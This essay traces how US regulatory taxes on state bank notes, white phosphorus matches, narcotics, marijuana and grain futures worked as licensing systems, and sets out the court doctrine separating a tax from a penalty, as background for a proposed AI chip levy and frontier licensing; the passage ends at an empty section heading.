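# Regulatory taxes that worked as licensing, from the National Firearms Act to the ozone-depleting chemicals excise

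## How a tax can do the work of a license

A regulatory tax is meant mainly to change or restrict conduct, whatever revenue it raises. Since the 1860s the United States Congress has used such taxes to control who may make, sell or own particular things, including bank notes, poisonous matches, narcotics, grain futures (contracts to buy or sell grain at a later date), machine guns and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It has usually combined the tax with registration, quotas or outright bans, and sometimes the tax served mainly as the legal basis for a system that worked like licensing in practice.

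In current AI debates, a chip levy would be a tax or fee on AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI systems. It would be charged per chip or on the chip's value at manufacture, import, sale or export. A frontier license would be official permission to train or release AI systems at or near the leading edge of capability. People who want to combine the two look to older cases because Congress has paired a charge with a permission before, and the record shows what happened when either the charge or the permission failed.

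### The vocabulary

An excise, such as the gasoline tax, is a tax on making, importing, selling or using a particular good or activity. An occupational tax is a yearly sum that a business pays for being in a trade, usually when it registers with the government. A license is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. A registry is an official record of who holds each taxed or controlled item.

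A quota is a legal ceiling on the quantity that firms may make, import or sell. An allowance is one firm's share of the quota, which the firm can sometimes sell to another. When a quota pushes the price above cost, the holders of allowances keep the difference as extra profit, which economists call scarcity rent. A tax on the same product can move some of that profit to the Treasury, as the 1989 excise on ozone-depleting chemicals did.

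### Price, record and approval

A regulatory tax can do three separate jobs, and Congress has often written more than one of them into the same statute.

The simplest way for a tax to work like a license is to raise the price until buyers give up. The rate needed depends on what else buyers can get. If a substitute costs one cent more, any tax above one cent makes the substitute cheaper, and the old product should disappear even if buyers' preferences don't change. If there is no substitute, the tax has to be more than buyers are willing to pay, and determined buyers may still pay it or turn to smugglers.

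A tax also creates records. Officials need to know who owes the tax to collect it, so taxpayers must register, keep books, file returns and put stamps or numbers on their packages. This gives officials a list of who makes or holds the item, which they can use for other purposes. The list remains useful at any tax rate, even as inflation weakens the price barrier created by a tax fixed in dollars.

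Finally, Congress can make lawful possession depend on an official's approval of the tax payment. Under the firearms tax of 1934, the buyer files an application with the money, an official checks the buyer and the item, and the item may change hands only after approval. Even if the tax becomes trivial, the wait, the scrutiny and the official's power to refuse still regulate purchases, so for the applicant such a tax differs little from a license.

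### The tax on state bank notes

Two early cases are the most forceful examples of a tax working through price. When the Civil War began, most American money was paper notes issued by state-chartered banks, and the resources backing those notes varied widely. Congress wanted a national currency. It authorised United States notes in 1862 and in 1863 created national banks that could issue their own notes.

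Congress at first taxed state banks' notes lightly, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869). In March 1863 it imposed a tax of 1 percent a year on notes up to a set proportion of each bank's capital, and 2 percent on the excess. In June 1864 it kept the 1 percent annual rate but required banks to pay monthly and to report each month how many notes they had in circulation. The Court thought it could "hardly be doubted" that Congress wanted these figures in order to regulate paper money later. In March 1865 Congress raised the rate to 10 percent, and in July 1866 it re-enacted the tax in broader terms, effective August 1.

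The 10 percent tax also had a different base. It fell on notes as banks paid them out, and national banks owed it too if they paid out state bank notes. A bank profited from its notes by lending them at interest, so a charge of ten cents on each dollar paid out would exceed a year's interest on any loan at a rate below 10 percent. Robinson, in the encyclopedia entry *Veazie Bank v. Fenno*, writes that the tax was meant to drive the notes out of circulation.

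The Veazie Bank, chartered by Maine, refused to pay. When the tax collector, Fenno, moved to seize its property, the bank paid under protest and sued to get the money back. Its lawyers argued that the tax was a "direct" one, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population, and that it destroyed a right the state had granted. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had run the Treasury when Congress created the national banks, rejected both arguments for the majority. He answered the complaint that the rate was ruinous by holding that courts cannot strike down a tax for being oppressive, because legislators answer to the voters for that. He added that Congress, having lawfully set out to supply a national currency, may protect it by restraining rival notes.

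Justice Nelson, joined by Justice Davis, dissented. He argued that a bank's circulating notes are debts, and that no government taxes debts as property. He put the yearly burden of this and the other bank taxes at about 16 percent, and he considered the measure a tax on the states' power to charter banks, one that "may annihilate those powers."

Chase's second answer rests on Congress's existing power over currency. *Veazie Bank* is therefore strong authority for taxing something out of existence when Congress could have restrained it directly, and weaker authority otherwise, although his first answer has no such condition.

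The Court described a currency made up almost entirely of state bank notes in 1861, and only of coin, United States notes and national bank notes by the end of 1869. The tax was not the only cause, since the government was issuing large amounts of replacement currency at the same time. Local paper also did not disappear at once. Congress extended the 10 percent rate to notes issued by towns and cities, and the government later sued the Merchants' National Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas for $160,000, the tax on $1.6 million of city notes that the bank had allegedly paid out between 1870 and 1873. According to the case summary on Justia, a legal database, the Court approved *Veazie Bank* and treated the tax as falling on the use of the notes as money, not on the notes themselves.

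### The tax on white phosphorus matches

Workers who made matches with white phosphorus risked phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw," in which the poison entered through decayed teeth and destroyed the jawbone. John B. Andrews's 1910 study for the federal Bureau of Labor, *Phosphorus Poisoning in the Match Industry in the United States*, covered 15 of the country's 16 match factories. Of their 3,591 workers, 65 percent were exposed to the fumes, including 95 percent of the women. Andrews found records of more than 100 cases, some fatal, including many at modern plants with good ventilation and dental checks.

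A safe substitute already existed in sesquisulphide of phosphorus, which French government chemists had found would also make matches that strike anywhere. The head of one American company put the extra cost at under 5 percent. That company had sold thousands of boxes of the safe match a few years earlier but dropped it because customers did not know the danger and competitors' matches were slightly cheaper. Competition also held back the states. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, explains that no state wanted to act first, for fear of driving the industry elsewhere.

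*An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set the rate at two cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 then cost about five cents, according to Moss, so the tax came to between ten and twenty cents a box, or two to four times the price. Switching to the safe match would have added at most about a quarter of a cent a box, and in theory a tax of half a cent would have been enough to move makers to it. Even a low-cost maker could not absorb the rate Congress chose, so the tax worked as a ban. For comparison, the Senate Finance Committee later described an ordinary revenue tax on matches of two cents per thousand, a tenth of the 1912 rate, as about 17 percent of the retail price.

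The statute also required record-keeping and a limited form of official approval. Every maker of white phosphorus matches had to register, keep books, submit to inspection, print a factory number on each package and post a bond of at least $1,000 with guarantors "satisfactory to the collector." Collectors could sell the tax stamps only to qualified manufacturers. Selling unstamped matches carried a fine of up to $1,000 and up to two years in prison.

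No American factory made white phosphorus matches after July 1, 1913, the day the tax on their manufacture began. *Progressive Ideas*, a chapter in the Department of Labor's history of job safety, credits the "prohibitive tax" with protecting the 3,000 workers affected. It also praises the Diamond Match Company for giving up its patent on the safe substitute. But *Annotations* (1911), a column in the medical journal *The Hospital*, reported that Diamond had already done so at President Taft's personal appeal by May 1911, almost a year before the tax passed.

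Some of the change therefore came before any tax was due. But the patent was not the only obstacle, since a company with a safe match on sale had withdrawn it over a small difference in cost. The prospect of a law also influenced the industry before Congress voted. When a congressional committee asked why the smaller manufacturers had accepted Diamond's earlier licensing terms, their spokesman, quoted by Moss, answered, "Through fear of impending legislation." Most likely, the free patent made switching cheap and the tax made the whole industry switch. Russia provides partial evidence that a tax could work by raising the price. Its government had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892 and doubled the rate in 1905. By 1906, fourteen years after the tax began, only one Russian match in fifty contained the poison, Andrews reports.

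An older match tax had restricted the trade, apparently without anyone planning it. During the Civil War Congress required a one-cent stamp on each small box, with discounts that grew with the size of the order and sixty days' credit for makers who could offer good security. Small workshops could neither order in bulk nor offer the security. Andrews counts 75 match factories in 1870 and 37 in 1880, and links the stamp to the rise of a monopoly. When Congress dropped the tax in 1883, retail prices in Baltimore fell by one and a half times its amount. The number of factories kept falling after repeal, to 16 by 1909, so the stamp was at most part of the cause, but payment terms can still decide who stays in a business as effectively as a licensing board.

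### Why Congress taxed what it could not ban

Congress may legislate only under powers that the Constitution lists, including the power to tax (the taxing power) and the power to regulate trade among the states and with foreign nations (the commerce power). Before the late 1930s, courts read the commerce power narrowly and left manufacture and sale within a single state to that state, so the match reformers could not simply ask for a national ban on production.

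The Supreme Court held in the *License Tax Cases* (1867) that the taxing power had no such boundary. In 1864 Congress had required federal "licenses" for a range of trades, including selling lottery tickets and retailing liquor. New York and New Jersey prohibited lottery sales, and Massachusetts prohibited most retail sales of liquor, but federal prosecutors still charged sellers in all three states with trading without the federal license. The sellers argued that a license confers authority to do something, that Congress has no power to authorise trade inside a state, and that the licenses were therefore void and nobody could be guilty of failing to buy one.

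The Court agreed about the limits of federal power but held that these licenses gave no authority and were "mere receipts for taxes." The federal government promised only that it would not prosecute a person who had paid. Licenses of this kind went back to 1794, when retailers of wine and imported spirits had to renew theirs every year, and the Court described them as a convenient way to tax a trade and find out who owed the money. Congress had by then removed the confusion by replacing the word "license" with "special tax" in 1866.

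The receipt therefore worked only partly as a license. Trading without it was a federal crime, but holding it gave no right to trade, and a state could still jail the holder for trading. The Court added that a federal license did carry authority where Congress had the power to regulate, as with coastal shipping or trade with Indian tribes.

The match statute follows this division of powers. Congress banned imports of white phosphorus matches from the start of 1913 and exports after the start of 1914, because foreign trade lay within its commerce power. It used the tax only for domestic factories. It could not have taxed the exports, since the Constitution forbids export taxes. That rule also bears directly on any levy on chips sold abroad.

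In *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (2026), a challenge to the firearms tax, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas restated the modern doctrine. A tax must raise at least some revenue, but Congress may impose it on activity that no other power allows it to regulate. The taxing power only lets Congress make people pay, so registration and approval requirements must be linked to collecting the tax unless another power supports them. A measure like the match tax fits this doctrine poorly, because its backers would have preferred that it raise nothing. The commerce power has grown to cover activities that substantially affect trade between states, so Congress could now license a nationally traded product without a tax.

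Lawmakers did not have that alternative in the early twentieth century, and they kept testing how far they could use a tax to control conduct. The Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on opium in 1919 and struck down a federal tax on employers of child labor in 1922.

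## The narcotics and marijuana taxes, 1914 to 1970

In December 1914 Congress passed the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act, the opium tax that the Supreme Court upheld in 1919. The Act stayed at the centre of federal drug law until 1970. The tax was one dollar a year, too little to make any dealer leave the trade, so whatever the Act achieved came from its paperwork and its rules about who could supply whom.

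### How the Harrison Act worked

The 1914 act, printed in *Public Acts of the Sixty-Third Congress of the United States*, begins with a registration requirement. From March 1915, everyone who produced, imported, made, sold, dispensed or gave away opium, coca leaves or their derivatives (including morphine, heroin and cocaine) had to register with the local collector of internal revenue and pay the occupational tax. Manufacturers, druggists, doctors, dentists and veterinary surgeons all paid the same one-dollar tax. The act set no qualifications, so collectors had no stated ground for refusing an applicant.

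Nobody could sell or give away the drugs except on the buyer's written order, on a form issued by the Commissioner of Internal Revenue. Collectors could sell the forms only to people who had registered and paid the tax, so no one else could lawfully buy from a wholesaler. The forms cost at most a dollar per hundred, and each was stamped with the buyer's name. The seller kept the order for two years, the buyer kept a duplicate, and federal, state and local officers could inspect both. Collectors could also demand a sworn return of the drugs a registrant had received in the previous three months, with quantities, dates and suppliers.

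Patients were also outside the system, but two exemptions let them obtain the drugs. A registered practitioner could dispense to a patient "in the course of his professional practice only," but had to record the amount, the date and the patient's name and address unless he attended the patient in person. A druggist could sell on a registered practitioner's signed prescription. The Act did not cover weak remedies, such as those with no more than a quarter of a grain of morphine to the ounce.

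Any breach carried up to five years in prison and a $2,000 fine. Possession by an unregistered person counted as evidence of guilt, and a defendant who relied on an exemption had to prove it.

In February 1919 Congress raised the yearly tax to $24 for manufacturers and importers, $12 for wholesalers, $6 for retailers and $3 for doctors. It also required a stamp on each package, taxed at one cent an ounce. The stamp was more useful as evidence than as a source of revenue, because a package without one now suggested an untaxed sale.

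### Who decided what counted as medicine

The Act did not mention addicts, and it was unclear whether its exemption for professional practice covered a doctor who gave an addict enough morphine to hold off withdrawal, with no plan to end the habit. Federal prosecutors argued that it did not, and in March 1919 they won two cases by five votes to four.

In *United States v. Doremus*, prosecutors charged a registered doctor with selling 500 heroin tablets to an addict named Ameris without an order form. The trial court dismissed the charge, holding that Congress had intruded on the states' police power, which is their power to protect health and morals. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that confining sales to registered dealers and genuine patients helped keep the trade "aboveboard and subject to inspection," and that Ameris might have resold some of the tablets untaxed. The four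 dissenters thought the order-form rule was merely an attempt by Congress to use the states' police power.

The defendant in *Webb v. United States* was a Memphis doctor who wrote more than 4,000 morphine prescriptions in eleven months at fifty cents each. Goldbaum, the druggist who filled them, bought thirty times as much morphine as the average druggist with a larger general business. One customer from another state left with ten prescriptions made out in ten false names. These were plainly sales, but the lower court had asked a much broader question, which was whether an order for morphine is a prescription if the doctor means only to keep a habitual user "comfortable by maintaining his customary use." The U.S. Supreme Court answered no in a single sentence, without citing medical evidence, and called the contrary view "so plain a perversion of meaning" that it needed no discussion.

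The Treasury turned that answer, given in an extreme case, into a general rule, which it published for its officers and taxpayers as Treasury Decision 2809. A doctor who supplied drugs to maintain an addict now fell outside the exemption, and since his patient could not get an order form, every dose was an illegal sale. In 1920 the Court also held that the exemption did not cover supplying drugs to satisfy an addict's craving, and in 1922 it let an indictment stand against a doctor who had prescribed one addict what it later estimated to be 3,000 ordinary doses.

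Several dozen cities opened clinics, most of them around 1919, that supplied addicts with narcotics cheaply and under supervision. Federal pressure had closed them by the mid-1920s.

*Linder v. United States* (1925) tested the rule on a much smaller scale. Linder, a doctor in Spokane, had given Ida Casey, an addict, one tablet of morphine and three of cocaine. The trial judge told the jury to convict if Linder had meant to satisfy her craving and to acquit if he had honestly believed that she had cancer or a stomach ulcer, so treating addiction itself could not count as medical practice.

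The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Justice McReynolds, who had dissented in both 1919 cases, wrote that direct control of medical practice was "beyond the power of the federal government." A tax law could regulate doctors only as far as necessary to collect the tax, and four tablets put no revenue at risk. He added that addicts "are diseased, and proper subjects for such treatment." He limited *Webb* and its successors to their facts, treating them as cases about bulk sales disguised as prescriptions.

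The Court's ruling restored the exemption to doctors on paper, but it came after the clinics had closed and gave them little to rely on. The Court said that good-faith practice depended on the evidence in each case, so a doctor could learn whether he had stayed within the law only by risking five years in prison. Tax officials also kept the older rule. *Opium, Etc., and Compounds, Manufacturers*, a chapter in a 1927 compilation of the internal revenue laws, still printed the *Webb* answer as Treasury Decision 2809. The compilation is weak evidence of what agents did in the field, but a cautious doctor or his lawyer would have looked there.

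In *Nigro v. United States* (1928), the Court confirmed that the rule against selling narcotics without an order form applied to everyone, registered or not. It upheld the Act as "a taxing measure, for otherwise it would be no law at all." According to Halbrook (2025), in *The Power to Tax, The Second Amendment, and the Search for Which*, the drafters of the 1934 firearms tax copied the Act's language to benefit from such rulings.

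### A hundred dollars an ounce

Three years after the firearms law, the Treasury asked Congress for a tax on marijuana (spelled "marihuana" in official documents at the time). Under the scheme described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Marihuana Taxing Bill* (1937), manufacturers and importers would pay an occupational tax of $24 a year, dealers $3, and growers, doctors and researchers $1. Every transfer would need an official order form, with exceptions such as medical prescriptions. When getting the form, the buyer would also pay a transfer tax of $1 an ounce if registered and $100 if not.

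The second rate, $100 an ounce, was prohibitive. At the Senate Finance Committee hearing, printed as *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937), Harry Anslinger, the head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, described growers near Baltimore who sold the drug in bulk at $20 a pound, or $1.25 an ounce. The tax was therefore eighty times the wholesale price, whereas the match tax had been two to four times the retail price.

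Asked whether revenue was the marijuana tax bill's primary purpose, Clinton Hester, the Treasury's lawyer, said it had to be, because the bill rested on the taxing power. Hemp farmers, who grew the same plant for fibre and seed, asked Congress to exempt them. Hester objected that Congress could punish unlicensed growing only if it first taxed growing, since the crime would be failing to pay. Registering lawful farms would also show officials where the legitimate crop was, so they could go after the rest. The committee kept the farmers in the bill and cut their tax from $5 to $1.

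The Treasury's marijuana tax departed from the Harrison Act on one point. The Harrison Act let only registered dealers buy order forms, which four justices had thought unconstitutional in 1919. The Treasury's lawyers did not want to test the point again, so they let unregistered people buy forms, but at a price that nobody would pay. In practice officials did not sell them forms even at that price. The government later argued that its regulations had barred unregistered buyers from getting a form at any price, and it conceded that apparently no unregistered person had ever tried to pay the tax in advance.

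### When paying the tax meant confessing

Nobody had tried to pay the marijuana tax, and the price was only one reason. The order form named the buyer and the seller, and the Internal Revenue Service kept a copy that state police could read. By 1965 possession of marijuana was a crime in every state, so paying the federal tax gave prosecutors written evidence of a state offence, while not paying was a federal crime.

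The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The Court first applied it to this kind of tax in two gambling cases of 1968. Federal law charged people who took bets a tax of $50 a year and an excise of 10 percent on the bets. Registrants had to give their names and addresses and those of their employees, and to display the tax stamp at their place of business. Tax offices had to give prosecutors lists of those who had paid. Every state except Nevada broadly prohibited gambling.

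The Court twice refused in the 1950s to let gamblers invoke the Fifth Amendment against the federal wagering tax, but it reversed its position in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Justice Harlan wrote that registration created "real and appreciable" hazards of self-incrimination, and that a person who properly claimed the privilege could not be convicted for failing to register or pay. The government offered to stop using the information against taxpayers, but the Court rejected the offer because Congress had wanted prosecutors to have it.

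*Grosso v. United States* (1968) applied the same rule to the 10 percent excise, which required a monthly return that only people in the betting business filed. Tax officials had been passing these returns to prosecutors, though no statute required it. The government relied on an older doctrine that lets it demand records from regulated businesses. The Court held that the doctrine covered records that firms customarily keep, that have some public character, and that are required for an essentially regulatory purpose. It did not cover questions aimed almost entirely at people already suspected of crime.

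Both rulings were narrow. Congress could still tax illegal activity, and the gamblers still owed the money. The rulings barred only criminal punishment for not paying. Justice Brennan added that Congress could avoid the problem by guaranteeing confidentiality or immunity, or by writing a law broad enough not to single out suspects. The Court extended the principle to the firearms registry in *Haynes v. United States*, also in 1968, and a marijuana case followed a year later.

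Timothy Leary, the psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, drove from New York to the Mexican border at Laredo, Texas, in December 1965. Mexican officials apparently turned his party back, and an American customs officer found marijuana in the car and on his daughter. A jury convicted him of charges that included transporting marijuana without paying the transfer tax.

In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court asked who would need to pay the $100 rate. State laws allowed licensed manufacturers, pharmacists, researchers and doctors to possess marijuana, but federal law required those people to register and pay the $1 rate. Patients and public officials needed no form. That left people who were almost certainly breaking state law, and applying for the form would identify them.

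The government replied that unregistered buyers could never have got a form, so the law was simply a ban and did not ask anyone to confess. The Court found from the 1937 hearings that Congress had meant to tax these buyers, not forbid them from buying. The Treasury had turned the tax into a ban by regulation to protect the law from a constitutional objection, and the Court held that this exceeded its authority.

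Later in 1969, in *Minor v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Harrison Act. James Minor, who had sold heroin to an undercover agent, argued that the order form would have incriminated him. The Court rejected this because his customer was unregistered and could not have obtained a form. Minor's only lawful course was not to sell, which would not have incriminated him. The stricter rule survived because it worked as a true license requirement, barring unlicensed people from the trade instead of letting them pay the tax and identify themselves.

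### A working registry or a revenue office practising medicine

The best evidence that the Harrison system worked is a Bureau of Narcotics figure that the Court quoted in *Minor*. In 1967 there were nearly 400,000 registered dealers, and officials reported four of them for narcotics violations. The figure also depends on how hard the Bureau looked, and the Bureau had an interest in a good record. But even if it missed ninety-nine offenders for each one it caught, only about one registrant in a thousand broke the law. Doctors and druggists had good reason to comply, since they had livelihoods to protect, the tax was trivial and the forms were only a modest nuisance.

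The registry also helped expose cheating by the people on it. Goldbaum had kept all the records the law required, which is probably how prosecutors could compare his purchases with those of other druggists.

The tax controlled only the legitimate trade. The same Bureau report listed 83 registered marijuana dealers nationwide in 1967, while the Court in *Leary* cited estimates of 3.5 million or more regular or occasional smokers. Congress removed heroin from medicine through laws separate from the tax. These covered imports and manufacture, and in 1956 Congress ordered holders of lawful heroin to surrender it.

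The case against the Treasury is strong on the treatment of addicts by their doctors. Congress had exempted professional practice without defining it, so the department's interpretation decided whether addicts could get maintenance treatment, a question on which tax collectors had no expertise and Congress had not voted. The department's defenders could fairly say that Webb and Goldbaum were running a drug business and had to be stopped, but the same interpretation also covered Linder's four tablets.

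Both verdicts can hold because the registry and the medical rule were separable. The Treasury could have kept its forms and inspections and left maintenance to state medical boards without making the tax harder to collect. The failure came from pairing an undefined exemption with heavy criminal penalties and leaving a revenue department to enforce both.

### The Controlled Substances Act

By 1969 Congress no longer needed the tax as a legal basis for controlling drugs. In *Minor* the Court remarked that the order-form rule would be valid even as a flat ban on certain sales, since Congress had other powers to support it. The following year Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, which repealed the narcotics and marijuana taxes and relied on the commerce power instead. In the act, Congress declared that even local dealing in these drugs substantially affects trade between the states.

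The new law dropped the tax but kept much of the old system. Manufacturers, distributors and practitioners still had to register, but now with the Attorney General, who could refuse a manufacturer on public-interest grounds and revoke a registration for causes listed in the Act. Congress sorted drugs into five schedules according to their medical use and potential for abuse. Drugs in the two most restricted schedules still required order forms, and the government set production quotas for them. Unlike the Treasury under the old taxes, the Attorney General had to obtain a scientific and medical evaluation from the health secretary before adding a drug to a schedule, and the secretary's findings on those matters were binding.

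The dispute over doctors' prescriptions continued after the tax ended. Federal rules still require a prescription to serve a legitimate medical purpose, which is close to the wording Congress added to the Harrison Act in 1919. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a case about doctors prescribing lethal drugs to dying patients, one opinion cited *Webb v. United States* (1919) for the meaning of the word "prescription".

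## The 1921 grain futures tax and its exemption for approved exchanges

Whereas the Harrison Act had paired a trivial tax with strict paperwork, in August 1921 Congress imposed a very heavy tax on grain futures and exempted trades made through exchanges approved by the Secretary of Agriculture. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down less than nine months later, and Congress then enacted nearly the same controls without the tax.

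### Twenty cents a bushel

The seller of a grain future promises to deliver a set quantity in a named later month at a price agreed now. Merchants and millers use futures to hedge, or protect themselves against price changes, and speculators use them to bet on prices. Most sellers never deliver grain, because they cancel the sale with an equal purchase before it falls due. Critics in Congress complained that large speculators pushed prices up and down, sometimes by "cornering" the market, or buying so much grain that sellers who still owed deliveries had to settle at the speculators' price.

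Members of Congress introduced about 200 bills to regulate, ban or tax futures from the 1880s on, according to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), today's futures regulator. An 1892 bill was meant to end trading in nearly all grain futures by taxing them at 20 cents a bushel. It passed the House but failed in the Senate, where Edward White, later Chief Justice, called it "flagrantly unconstitutional legislation." The Cotton Futures Act of 1914, re-enacted in 1916, imposed a prohibitive tax only on cotton futures that did not meet federal requirements.

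The Future Trading Act (U.S. Congress, 1921) combined the 1892 bill's tax rate with the cotton law's exemption. It taxed every futures contract in wheat, corn, oats, barley, rye, flax or sorghum at 20 cents a bushel, with two exceptions. Farmers and people who already owned the grain could sell it forward untaxed. Anyone who traded through a member of a "contract market," the act's name for an approved exchange, was also exempt if they kept a written record for three years. A separate section taxed options on grain at the same rate, with no exemptions.

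Wheat sold for $1.05 a bushel when opponents took the act to court, so the tax came to about 19 percent of the price. Oats had mostly sold below 40 cents in the three decades before the First World War, and at 40 cents the tax would have been half the price. The seller of a contract for 5,000 bushels of wheat, worth $5,250, would have owed $1,000. The ordinary federal tax on the same contract, two cents per $100 of value, was about a dollar.

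The tax of 20 cents a bushel was far more than traders' profits could cover. The Chicago Board of Trade, the largest grain exchange, told the courts that buyers who moved grain from farms to foreign markets earned at most two cents a bushel, down from five to eight cents before they could hedge with futures. The exchange had a reason to quote a low figure, since it was arguing that futures made marketing cheaper, but even a buyer earning eight cents could not have paid the tax. The tax also applied to every sale, so the same bushel could be taxed many times. Witnesses told a Senate committee that Chicago traders sold nearly 20 billion bushels a year for future delivery and delivered less than 1 percent of that. The tax on this volume would have been about $4 billion a year, more than ten times the value of all the grain sold for cash on the exchange in 1922, priced at $1.05 a bushel.

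Anyone who sold without paying faced an extra charge of half the tax, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Futures traders therefore had to use an approved exchange or stop trading.

### What an exchange had to do

To be approved, an exchange had to meet six conditions. It had to operate in a market city where enough physical grain was sold to show the value of each grade, with official weighing and inspection. It had to make its members record all their grain trades as the Secretary of Agriculture directed, stop them from spreading false crop or market reports, and prevent price manipulation and corners. It had to admit representatives of farmers' cooperatives and let the cooperatives distribute their earnings to their members, even if its rules barred commission rebates. It also had to carry out the orders of a three-member commission, on which the Attorney General sat with the heads of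 the Agriculture and Commerce departments.

The commission could suspend an exchange's approval for six months or revoke it. It could also order every approved exchange to refuse to deal with a trader who broke the act or tried to manipulate prices. Exchanges and traders could appeal to a federal court. A licensing statute would have contained much the same provisions, but with a ban on unlicensed trading instead of a tax.

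The Chicago directors decided to comply. Eight of the exchange's 1,610 members sued to stop them, mainly because they objected to admitting cooperatives. Members earned their living from fixed commissions, and a cooperative with a seat could return its commissions to its farmers. The eight argued that this would ruin their business and destroy the value of their memberships, which sold for more than $7,000 each.

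Justice Louis Brandeis, who agreed that the act was unconstitutional, doubted that these members had the right to sue, because most of their fellow members might expect to gain from it. The tax would close the "bucket shops," where the public gambled on grain prices without using an exchange, and their customers would turn to the few approved exchanges. The exemption was therefore worth money to the exchanges that held it, much as an allowance is under a quota.

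Normally a taxpayer must pay first and then sue for a refund. The Supreme Court made an exception because members would have had to pay and sue over many trades every day. If an exchange had tested the law by refusing to seek approval, an important part of its members' business would have stopped. In an interim order, *Hill v. Wallace* (1921), the Court let the Secretary approve the Chicago exchange temporarily without enforcing the disputed rules on records and cooperatives.

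### A tax or a penalty

The Court decided the grain case on May 15, 1922, the same day as the challenge to the federal tax on child labor. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote both opinions. In 1918 the Court had struck down a law that barred goods from interstate trade if children had worked in the factories that made them. Congress then taxed mines and factories that employed children below set ages, at 10 percent of their net profits for the whole year.

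In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), a North Carolina company had paid $6,312.79 because a boy under fourteen worked in its factory during 1919. Taft accepted that a tax may discourage what it falls on and still be a tax. He found four features that made this one a penalty:

- Congress had set out a detailed course of conduct for employers and charged a heavy sum for departing from it.
- The sum was the same whether a company employed five hundred children for a year or one child for a day.
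- An employer who did not know that the child was under age owed nothing, and the law attaches that kind of excuse to penalties, not taxes.
- Labor Department officials, as well as tax officers, could inspect the factory.

The government relied on the Court's earlier decisions upholding severe taxes. Taft replied that the 10 percent tax on state bank notes had simply raised the rate of a lawful tax on a subject Congress could already control. He treated the tax on margarine colored yellow to look like butter similarly. Congress had raised it from two cents to ten cents a pound while taxing white margarine at a quarter of a cent, but it had not told manufacturers how to run their businesses. The narcotics rules had survived because they helped officials collect the narcotics tax. If Congress could regulate anything by attaching a charge to disobedience, he wrote, the "magic" of the word "tax"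 would remove the limits on federal power.

Taft then held in *Hill v. Wallace* (1922) that this reasoning "completely covers" the grain tax. The government's lawyers had argued that the six conditions sorted taxable contracts from exempt ones, just as Congress had taxed white phosphorus matches and left other matches alone. Taft answered that many of the conditions could not help collect a tax. Preventing market corners, for example, raises no revenue, and neither does admitting cooperatives to an exchange. Congress had also stated in the title that the act regulated boards of trade.

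The grain tax resembled an ordinary tax more than the child labor tax did. It rose with each bushel sold, applied whether or not the seller knew the rules, and was payable through stamps or another method chosen by the Treasury. Taft did not discuss these differences and based his decision on the size of the tax and the breadth of the conditions for exemption.

The government also argued that the commerce power could support the act. Taft rejected this because the act did not mention interstate commerce, but he said Congress could regulate futures sales made inside Chicago if it found, from evidence, that they directly obstructed or burdened trade between the states. The Court left the tax on options standing, then struck it down as a penalty in *Trusler v. Crooks* (1926).

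### The same controls under another power

Congress followed Taft's hint, and President Harding signed the Grain Futures Act on September 21, 1922, four months after the decision. *Harding Signs Grain Trading Act* reported that the new law followed the same lines as the old one but rested on the power to regulate interstate commerce. The Act kept approval by the Secretary, the three-member commission and the conditions on records, false reports, manipulation and cooperatives. In place of the tax, Congress barred people from using the mails or interstate telephone and telegraph lines for futures trading outside approved exchanges, with an exception for farmers and owners of grain. The Act also included a finding that manipulation of futures prices burdened interstate trade in grain.

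The Chicago exchange sued again, this time in its own name. Its lawyer argued that Congress had changed nothing important and had only written its reasons into the law. Taft, writing for the majority in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Olsen* (1923), considered Congress's finding decisive and said that *Hill* now supported the act. Most of the grain sold for cash in Chicago came from states to the west and north, and much of it went on to the eastern states and abroad, so the exchange was in the middle of an interstate flow of grain.

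He also relied on an account by Julius Barnes, who had headed the government's wartime grain corporation, of how futures disrupted that flow in May 1922. A few large buyers held contracts for more wheat than Chicago had. Frightened millers and exporters rushed to buy back their hedges, and the price rose. Dealers then shipped wheat to Chicago from Omaha, Kansas City and Minneapolis, where mills would soon need it. By the end of the month ten or twelve million bushels had piled up in Chicago, more than the market could absorb, and the price collapsed.

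The Court upheld the act, with Justices McReynolds and Sutherland dissenting. It did not rule on the power to exclude individual traders. It also did not rule on the communications ban, because the ban did not affect the exchange or its members.

In June 1923, with the law secure, the new Grain Futures Administration required daily reports of every large trader's position, a system the CFTC still uses. Agriculture secretaries suspended the reports in 1927 and 1932 after complaints that they scared off buyers and depressed prices. The agency studied the first suspension and concluded that the reports had not discouraged buyers. During the second, wheat, corn and oat futures fell to record lows, although the Depression makes that weak evidence either way. In 1936 Congress extended the law to cotton, butter, eggs and other goods and renamed it the Commodity Exchange Act.

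### The test after the health insurance case

The distinction between a tax and a penalty became prominent again in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment with their tax return. Congress called the payment a penalty. Five justices concluded that the commerce power did not support the requirement, but a different majority of five, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, upheld the payment as a tax.

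Roberts looked at how the payment worked rather than what it was called. The Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* explains that the payment was not prohibitory and did not depend on whether a person knowingly broke a rule, and that the Internal Revenue Service collected it like other taxes. By statute it could never exceed the price of insurance, so people could realistically choose to pay it instead of buying insurance, and the government expected about four million a year to do so. The child labor tax differed on each point. It took a tenth of a company's profits for a single violation and excused employers who did not know the child's age, and labor inspectors helped enforce it.

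Cushman's *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power* traces the distinction back to *Bailey*, which Roberts applied rather than overruled. Critics thought he had abandoned it in practice. *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Triumph of Fig-Leaf Federalism* (2012) accuses the Court of inventing a rule "ready-made for this case" so that it could read a penalty as a tax.

### Would the 1921 design pass today?

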